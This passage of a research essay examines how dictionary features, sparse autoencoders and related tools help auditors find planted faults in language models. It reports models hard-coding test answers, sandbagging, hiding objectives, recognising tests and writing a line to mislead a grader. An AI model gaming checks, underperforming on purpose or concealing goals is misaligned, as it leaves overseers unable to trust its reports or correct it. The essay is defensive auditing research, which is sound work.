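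The broad concept also didn't help agents who could get it elsewhere. Agents who could search only the first stage's training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. Agents who could also search the second stage's data did worse, because they mostly searched that data.

### A relevant feature is not yet a finding

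AuditBench covers many more models: 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents about it. They then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit to the behaviour, which gives four models per behaviour. An agent built from Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if an AI classifier found the right behaviour among them.

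The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many openings for the test model to continue as plain text, without reading activations. SAE features gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

The agent saw only a filtered list of features. The researchers ran each model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those it classed as low-level or grammatical, then scored how well the features at each token fitted a common theme. The researchers discarded every token that scored below 0.4, because a lower cut-off let in too much noise and a higher one removed too much.

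This filter affects the level of detail without changing the dictionary. It favours themes that several features share, so the agent may never see a single precise feature that fires among unrelated ones, even though that feature could be the only clue to some planted behaviours.

SAE features did help in one case, where the model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the bias became clear.

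Chance alone would produce a gap that large in one or two of every hundred comparisons, and the researchers picked this case from many, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. The agent's questions are stronger evidence, because they followed from the features. But the features weren't essential, since two of the tools that generate prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution. One of its features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This label is narrower than "AI governance" and directly relevant, but it did not lead the agent to the behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coded answers.

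I think the regulation features worked better because the topic alone was nearly enough to find the bias, not because the features were broader. Both sets of features name a topic, and neither describes what the model does wrong. For regulation, questions about a particular law bring out the bias. For programming, the agent also had to think of setting a problem with no solution and then checking whether the code really solved it. A broader label such as "programming" would have helped even less. The agent needed a label for the conduct, such as "writes the expected answers into the code".

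A narrow label can therefore specify the wrong detail. In the rectangle problem, "rectangles measured in metres" is narrower than "geometry", but it doesn't help a reviewer discover that the model reported the wrong side.

In a third case, the choice of prompts probably mattered more than the features. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped. The SAE tool ran on general prompts, which may have contained nothing about Anthropic for a feature to respond to. Another tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, and some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

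### A broad feature from a very wide dictionary

An auditor who also has an earlier version of a model can look for features that have changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

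They searched a dictionary of 2.1 million features in four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and find the change in each feature's average value.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and see whether the model starts to misbehave while remaining coherent.
4. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect, and check that subtracting them makes the badly trained models behave better.

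The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it largely suppressed such answers in the badly trained models. The change in this feature alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample from each model they called misaligned.

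This feature is broad. Its activation rose after training on insecure code, bad health advice and bad car advice, and it responds more to the character of a long passage than to particular words. But it comes from a far wider dictionary than most in earlier sections, so an overseer who uses a wide dictionary isn't limited to narrow concepts.

The feature's breadth also made it informative. "Bad advice about cars" describes the training accurately, but an auditor would need a broader description like "plays a malicious character" to have reason to expect the model to suggest robbing a bank.

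The feature could also provide an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment in the ordinary tests. Mild misalignment appeared in those tests when 25% of the health advice examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad.

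Some of the other nine features were narrower, and several concerned sarcasm. Strengthening the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors. Strengthening the "sarcasm/satire" feature did cause factual errors. In models trained on obviously wrong advice, a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active, and these models gave more absurd answers. In models trained on subtly wrong advice, a feature for understatement was more active.

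The broad feature is therefore enough for an overseer who needs to know whether training has gone wrong. An overseer who wants to predict what kind of harm to expect also needs the narrower features. Grouping these features into one supernode called "misaligned persona" would hide the differences between them.

The perfect separation is less impressive because the researchers selected the features partly for having risen in nine of the same misaligned models. Wang and colleagues also call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could easily detect it, and the retraining was brief. When they repeated the first step using only the training examples, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to recognise those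 four as worrying among the 100.

The finding seems to extend beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after similar training. Features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. An overseer who watches only for worrying features to appear would miss the weakening of the safety and assistant features.

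### When a broad label also fits an honest model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which human auditors looked for sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two, and classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

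The auditors did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers tried a public set of SAEs on the two sandbagging models. They "remain largely divided" on whether the SAEs would have helped.

Some of the strongest features had suspicious labels, such as ones about programming errors, hedging and refusal. Features like these were less common in the original Llama model, where more of the top features concerned the task. But the original model's top feature on the tests had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the tests involved no explicit refusals. An auditor could easily have wrongly concluded from this label that the original model was sandbagging.

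Another feature, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", looked more promising. In one of the sandbagging models, it fired more on the tests than on ordinary chat. However, a short list of the strongest features would have left it out. It also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and the clearest evidence came from comparisons with versions of the model that the auditors did not have.

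The label is also too broad for this decision, because it fits both an honest model that admits it might be wrong and a model that gets answers wrong on purpose. An auditor would need a concept like "gives a wrong answer deliberately", and the models may not have had one. The team had trained this model to imitate a weaker one, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that such training may create a reflex without the model understanding that it is underperforming. If the model doesn't represent the concept, a dictionary of any width will fail to find it.

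### What has reached release assessments?

Developers also use these tools on models they plan to release, where nobody has planted a fault or knows the right answer. They publish some of the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include results from using interpretability tools on questions such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this. Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the answers.

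That suspicion matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 by running an NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and having an AI grader read the explanations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts contained signs that the model recognised a test, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it did. Anthropic reports that these signs appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on its website.

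Many explanations mention evaluation in some sense, such as "careful evaluation of multiple sources", without suggesting that the model recognises that it is being tested. The grader had to separate these from the explanations that do suggest it, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. A feature labelled "evaluation" would be nearly useless for making this distinction, however faithful it was, because the label covers both kinds.

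The same audit of Opus 4.6 traced why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a transcript where the model switched to Russian, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. In all five transcripts the researchers studied, the explanations repeatedly named the language the model went on to use, and rarely any other. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Explanations that mentioned only a "foreign language" would have been a weaker clue, because they wouldn't have shown which language the model was about to use.

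In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA helped interpret a suspicious act. Despite instructions not to use macros in a script, the model used one and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader. The concept "reasoning about a grader" would have been too broad to reveal that, because a model can also think about its grader while trying to follow the rules.

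These explanations may have added less than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases from the NLA paper, including the language switching, and described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. In every case, the cause the NLA suggested was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have hinted at them, but a capable auditor could probably have thought of these causes without an NLA.

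The explanations may have been mainly useful for choosing between guesses. In these accounts, the tools helped to explain odd behaviour and to judge how far to trust a test result, but none of the accounts reports that a feature determined whether a model was released.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues also ran a larger test on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for anything unexpected in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function written as randomNum(max, min). After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

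Each experiment of this kind provides a question with a known answer: would this edit change the behaviour? Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In some versions of the test it could also consult SAE features, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. The score is the chance that an edit that mattered gets a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors, on the same 1,294 questions about Gemma:

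| Predictor | Conversation only | With SAE features | With an NLA | With an activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 | 0.784 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers also varied how many tokens Opus could inspect at a time, from 16 to 64, with up to 15 SAE features for each token. This made no reliable difference, but it changed only the amount of detail, not how broad the concepts were.

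An overly broad concept seems to have caused the error in one example. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in the channel "xqc". The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name. Gemma had actually copied the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. The concept "famous streamer" describes xqc whether Gemma recalled the name from memory or copied it.

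More often, the outputs named the right concepts but didn't connect them. They usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but an AI judge found an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered. Narrower concepts would not fix this, because a feature can be precise without showing whether it affected the behaviour. A feature for "parameters called max and min" would precisely identify the cause of the randomNum mistake, but it would fire on that prompt whether or not the names misled the model.

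An intervention or an attribution graph might show the connection. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because using them comes too close to running the experiment, and they didn't test any tools that trace circuits. Their result is therefore evidence against treating a list of concepts as a causal explanation, but not against circuit tracing.

They also suggest why similar tools do better in auditing games. A planted fault often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in an answer about omelettes. Even a broad concept is then enough to raise suspicion, because anything on that subject is out of place. When behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, and concepts for everything else in the prompt are also active. Success in an auditing game is therefore better evidence that a tool can flag something odd than that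 it can explain an ordinary mistake, such as the wrong answer to the rectangle problem.

### Was the level of detail to blame?

When an auditor with a list of features fails, the concepts may have been too broad or too narrow, or there may be another cause. To help separate these possibilities, Sheshadri and colleagues told an AI judge the true behaviour and asked whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer, so if the judge finds good evidence and the auditor still fails, the auditor or the amount of noise is more likely to be the problem than the concepts.

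If the judge finds nothing, the concept was either missing from the output or covered by a label that was too broad. To find out which, someone can show the judge the narrower features within each broad concept. The broad label was the problem only if the judge then finds the evidence.

Noise in a tool's output can make an auditor much less successful. One AuditBench tool was meant to make the models more honest by adding a direction to their activations. This often led the models to confess to faults they did not have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A long list of features with alarming labels could mislead an auditor in the same way.

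The auditor may also have been too weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools. But Karvonen and colleagues tested much stronger predictors, which also gained nothing, so better auditors may not be enough.

How researchers plant a fault also affects the results. On AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from invented documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, the five tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Nobody knows which type is more like a real model with a hidden fault.

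We have found no study so far that has people do the auditing and varies only the breadth of the concepts. Recent human audits had other aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an AI agent to check five models. The pair caught all three that would sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide this.

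The time audits take may be part of the reason. A study would need about 170 audits in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 35% to 50%. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, comparing just two levels of detail would take more than 16,000 person-hours. Shorter audits would reduce that total, but people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer.

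AI agents could run the comparison first. AuditBench already uses 896 runs per set of tools, more than enough to detect a difference of that size. Every agent would receive the same prompts, the same number of labels and features from the same dictionary. Only the grouping would change, from single features to broad supernodes. Human auditors could then repeat the comparison on the behaviours where grouping changed the agents' results most.

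## When is it worth building a dictionary for the task?

Regrouping features can't help an auditor if the dictionary lacks the concept that matters. The SAE in the 2026 auditing game had no feature for reward model errors, but a dictionary built for that audit might have had one. Researchers can build such a dictionary in four ways:

| Method | What they must know or have first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
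| Train an SAE on text from the domain | Which text matters | A full training run, and new labels for every feature |
| Adapt a general SAE | Which text matters, and a general SAE to start from | A shorter training run, and checking whether the old labels still fit |
| Learn features from labelled examples | The concepts themselves | Labelling examples of each concept |
| Learn features from the difference between two versions of a model | A second version without the suspected fault | Running both versions, and working out which differences matter |

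### Why the training text matters

An SAE tends to learn a concept only if a feature for it lowers the average error. Suppose each of two concepts adds 1 to the squared error whenever it occurs without a feature. In general web text, the first occurs in one of every 1,000 activations and the second in one of every million. A feature for the first lowers the average error by 0.001 and a feature for the second by 0.000001, so a dictionary with limited room will represent the first. In text from a specialist field, the second concept might occur in one of every 500 activations. A feature for it would then lower the average error by 0.002, and the dictionary would probably include it.

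A dictionary trained on one domain can therefore have narrow concepts without being very wide. By the same reasoning, it loses concepts that are rare in that domain, even if they are common elsewhere.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs trained only on GPT-2 Small's activations for one task with SAEs trained on its activations for general web text. The task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the right name, in this case "Anna". The researchers replaced activations in the parts of the model that do this task with each SAE's reconstruction, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. Only the SAEs trained on the task did well. The general ones were also worse for changing one name into another.

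The test was unusually easy for the task SAEs because its sentences followed the same templates as the training sentences. The gain could be smaller in a much more varied domain, such as medicine or computer security.

### One audit, two SAEs

The comparison most relevant to oversight comes from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which tested AI agents on the model that exploits reward model errors. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The team had also used this test to develop the agent, and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

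Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test of two SAEs. Agents could succeed with the one trained on the same data as the audited model, including the invented documents about reward models, but failed with the one trained on text without those documents. The people who trained the first SAE only had to include the model's own training data, and did not have to know what the fault was or which documents had caused it.

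According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the best success rate for any set of tools was 44%, and a run took three to eight hours. Boyer also concludes that an agent seemed to need either the interpretability tools or a way to search the training data. If either is enough, the SAE may only have been another way to search.

### Was the SAE just a search engine?

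Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection themselves. An agent that looks up a feature usually sees the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages come from the SAE's training text, they may include the invented documents, and the agent can read the answer there without learning anything from the audited model.

Some results support the objection. In the 2026 version of the game, agents that could search the right part of the training data did not need an SAE. Researchers have also given an AI agent a database of activations, each stored with its source text, instead of a trained dictionary. The agent looked up relevant activations, formed a theory about what they had in common and tested it with a simple classifier. It did better than agents with SAEs at discovering concepts and at getting models to reveal secrets, and it used far fewer resources.

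But search can't explain everything the SAE features did. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier work on the same model often found features for reward models active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The marker is the same in every conversation and has nothing to do with reward models, so searching for similar text would not lead to the invented documents. The features must have responded to something in the model's activations. Perhaps an SAE needs the documents to learn the concept and can then show where the model uses it.

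Two experiments could help settle this. In the first, agents would see each feature's label and where it fires in the model's answers, but no passages from the SAE's training text. The labels would also be written by someone who had not seen that text. If the agents still succeeded, they would not have been reading the answer in a document. In the second, researchers would train an SAE on the same documents, but using activations from the original model, before it learned about the errors. If agents did equally well with that SAE, their success would not depend on anything the audited model had learned.

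Searching the training data is still useful if the auditor has it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features for this purpose. It records each feature's highest value across a text, so each text gets a list of concept scores that people can use to search, filter and cluster the data. This method matched or beat other methods at finding texts with a given property. It also found an accidental pattern in the training data of the open model Tulu 3 that the model had learned to follow.

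An outside auditor may not have the training data, and even a developer's SAE can miss a few documents among trillions of words. Suppose the documents that cause a fault make up one in 10 million of the training tokens, and the SAE is trained on a random sample of a billion tokens. The sample would contain about 100 tokens from those documents, which is probably too few for the SAE to learn a feature for them. If a developer already suspects part of the training data, it makes sense to include more of that part in the sample.

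### Adapting a general SAE to chat

Most text on the web does not look like a conversation with an AI model, so a general SAE may represent such conversations poorly. In their 2025 report, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training the SAE further on chat data would help. They worked on a common oversight problem, building detectors for harmful intent in user prompts that also contain a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They tested the detectors on jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

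The team expected SAE features to do well, because a detector that can use only a few readable concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. But an ordinary linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks, while a detector that used a single SAE feature could not even fit its training examples. With about 20 features, a detector could fit them and handle similar prompts, but was clearly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped only partly. Partly because of these results, the team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

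The need for 20 features suggests that these SAEs had no single feature for harmful intent. An overseer who watched only the feature with the most promising label would have missed many harmful prompts. A supernode of 20 features would have caught more, but would still have been less reliable than the probe when users tried a new trick.

Another, less obvious drawback of adapting an SAE is that existing feature labels may no longer fit. In the hedging experiments on Gemma 2 2B, existing features changed direction when researchers added new ones and continued training. Further training on chat data could have a similar effect.

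### Features from labelled examples

A linear probe is in effect a dictionary with one feature. Makelov and colleagues built larger dictionaries from labelled examples for the sentences about Anna and Tom. They described each sentence by three attributes: who receives the object, who gives it, and which of the two names comes first. The direction for a value of an attribute, such as "the receiver is Anna", is

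$$u_{\text{Anna}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{receiver is Anna}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

where $x$ is the activation. They averaged the activations for all sentences in which Anna receives the object, then subtracted the average for all sentences. A sentence's reconstruction is the overall average plus three such directions, one for each attribute. Every feature has the right label from the start, because the label is what defined it.

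The researchers also used these dictionaries as a benchmark for SAEs. To change the receiver from Anna to Mary, they removed one direction from the activation and added another. They then checked whether the model gave the same next word as it did with the activation from a sentence that really had Mary as the receiver. With SAEs, they could likewise remove only one feature and add only one.

The oldest SAE design did much worse than the labelled dictionaries, but two newer designs came close to matching them. The best results came when the researchers could pick whichever features worked for each edit, regardless of what those features seemed to mean. An overseer usually has to pick features by their labels, which is harder.

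A dictionary can also pass this test without separating the attributes. With 220 possible names in each of the two roles and two possible orders, 442 features are enough to represent every attribute separately, while a dictionary with a feature for every combination would need about 97,000. Such a dictionary could describe each sentence with a single feature, and swapping that feature would produce the right answer, but it would replace both names and the order at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. An auditor who tests narrow features can do the same, since a successful edit is weak evidence about a concept if it also changed several others.

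Most of the work in building a labelled dictionary is finding out which concepts to label. Makelov and colleagues could rely on a detailed earlier study of how GPT-2 Small does the task they chose, and they still call the choice of attributes crucial. The work grows with the number of attributes, and few oversight questions have already been studied in such detail.

### Features from the difference between two versions

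Researchers need to know much less about the concept when they can compare the model with an earlier version. In its audit of emergent misalignment, described in the previous section, OpenAI ranked features from an existing dictionary by how much bad training had increased their activation. Researchers can also work directly with the difference in activations between the two versions, or train a dictionary on both.

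Comparisons like this can be very informative after narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on one restricted kind of text. Such training leaves traces in the activations that people or AI agents can use to work out the general content of the training data. Tests covered models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including some with implanted false facts and some with emergent misalignment. An AI agent given the activation differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as often as agents that could only prompt the model, and was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

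The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns its narrow training text too closely. If so, a fault that arises gradually during varied training should leave fainter traces. Many of the models in auditing games got their faults from narrow fine-tuning, so comparing versions may work better in those games than it would on a model that a developer plans to release.

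OpenAI points out two more limits. Auditors need two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and the features that change most need not cause the misbehaviour. Its alternative is to estimate each feature's effect on the output. Switching off feature $i$ changes the activation by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$, so the feature's contribution to an output score $y$ is approximately

$$f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x y$$

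Here $\nabla_x y$ is how quickly the score changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose bad training raises one feature from 0 to 4 and another from 0 to 1. If each unit of the first adds 0.1 to the score and each unit of the second adds 2, the first feature adds only 0.4 in total, while the second adds 2. Ranking the features by how much they changed would therefore give the wrong order to an auditor looking for what raised the score.

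This estimate needs only one model, but someone has to choose which output to explain. It also assumes that effects grow in proportion to a feature's value. This assumption often fails for large changes, so the features with the largest estimated effects still need an intervention test.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth training at all. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the good and bad results come from different kinds of task. They think SAEs are often the wrong tool when the concept is known beforehand, as in "Does this prompt ask for help with a weapon?", and especially good when the concept is the answer, as in "What do the prompts that this model refuses have in common?" A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say in advance that it will answer the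 question, even if people have thought of it before.

There is fairly strong evidence that SAE features have no consistent advantage over simple baselines for detecting known concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 tasks that included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and usually contains less. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn the concept directly from the activation.

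Researchers can train a probe only for a concept someone has already named, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts. They have used such lists to find concepts that predict which headlines people click on and which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. Similarly, the dictionary used to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku contained features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, though nobody had specified those features in advance.

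The claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery is less well supported. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs on finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, where the researcher may not know what to look for. The SAEs seemed promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. The agent with a database of activations also beat SAE agents at discovery. So an SAE may be better than a probe for an open question, but it may not be the best tool available.

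There are also exceptions where SAEs do well on known concepts. In Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, detectors built on SAE features generalised better than the alternatives at detecting personal data, a known concept. Goodfire was reporting on its own work, but Peng, Movva and colleagues also acknowledge a growing number of good results on known concepts.

Overseers can still sensibly use this distinction to decide what to build first. An overseer who has examples of a listed harm and wants to screen prompts for it should start with a probe trained on labelled examples, and build an SAE only if the probe fails. If the overseer suspects a fault but can't name it, there is nothing to label, so an SAE trained on the model's own data is a reasonable choice, provided that someone also tries a plain search of the same data.

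### What the builders did not expect

A dictionary made from labelled examples contains only the concepts that someone chose to label. For the rectangle problem, a builder might label examples of "failed to solve the equation", "solved the equation" and "reported the longer side". Suppose the model answered 8 because a worked example earlier in the conversation had that answer. The dictionary has no feature for copying an earlier answer, but "reported the longer side" could still fire, because 8 is the longer side. The reviewer would then get an explanation that is short and easy to read but wrong.

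The other methods are more open to unexpected findings, but each can miss things. An SAE trained on single school problems would probably not learn a feature for copying from a worked example, since its training text had no worked examples. A comparison with an earlier version of the model would miss the copying if both versions did it.

Reviewers may mistake this problem for success, because a dictionary built around one theory will describe most cases in that theory's terms, and the consistency can look like confirmation. Running a general dictionary on the same cases helps reveal influential features that have no counterpart in the task-built one. An intervention would help too. Weakening "reported the longer side" would probably leave the answer at 8, which would suggest that the answer doesn't depend on that feature.

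### One fixed dictionary for many models

A dictionary built for one task or model also makes comparisons difficult, because its features have no fixed counterparts in the next model's dictionary. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, from July 2026, accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a common set of concepts. Its atlas is a single dictionary of 65,536 features, trained on the activations of four similarly sized models processing the same text. The four models share one encoder, but each has its own decoder. An AI model labels the features once. To audit a fifth model, researchers keep the features and labels and train only a new decoder, which translates feature values into that model's activations.

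An auditor can then compare how strongly each model uses the same feature, such as one for phishing and other deceptive requests. But the fit can be much worse for a model added after the atlas is built. The atlases explained 47% to 69% of the variance in the models they were built from, but only 41% for Mistral and 27% for Qwen when those models were added later. Qwen's figure was 47% when it was one of the original four.

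The feature values also come from the reference models, not the model under audit. If "geometry" is active on the rectangle problem, the reference models represented geometry. The new decoder shows how the audited model's activations usually vary with that feature, but not whether the audited model represented geometry on this problem. The paper therefore calls for further evidence, such as an intervention, before anyone treats an active feature as a finding about the audited model.

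Anything unusual about the new model should end up in what the atlas fails to reconstruct, so the method trains a second, smaller SAE on the remainder. To test this, the researchers trained Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand. They ranked the features of the second SAE by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the objective than in ordinary ones. A feature for the objective came first in every run. On the Mistral models, they compared this with two dictionaries trained from scratch:

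| | Average rank of the best relevant feature | Training for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas and second SAE | 1 | About 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts |
| SAE for the audited model alone | 12 | 400 million tokens |
| Dictionary shared with one other model | 9 | 400 million tokens |

The token counts in the table exclude the 150 million tokens used to build the atlas, but those are spread over every model it helps to audit.

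The ranks overstate the atlas's advantage. Someone who read the top 20 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods. The audit prompts had also already made the models reveal their objectives, so the researchers knew which transcripts to compare, and an auditor who knows that hardly needs a dictionary.

The training text may also explain part of the difference. For one of the dessert models, the second SAE was trained on about 17,000 token positions, and 59% of them came from responses to the prompts that brought out the objective. The share is very unlikely to have been as high in the 400 million tokens used for the other dictionaries. The second SAE was therefore also built for the task, and it might have ranked the objective highly even without the atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much the atlas adds.

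The choice of reference models also matters, because a fault they all share becomes part of the atlas and looks normal in every later audit. If all four flatter their users, a fifth model's flattery will probably not appear in the remainder. To detect it, an auditor needs either a reference model that does not flatter or a probe trained on labelled examples of flattery.
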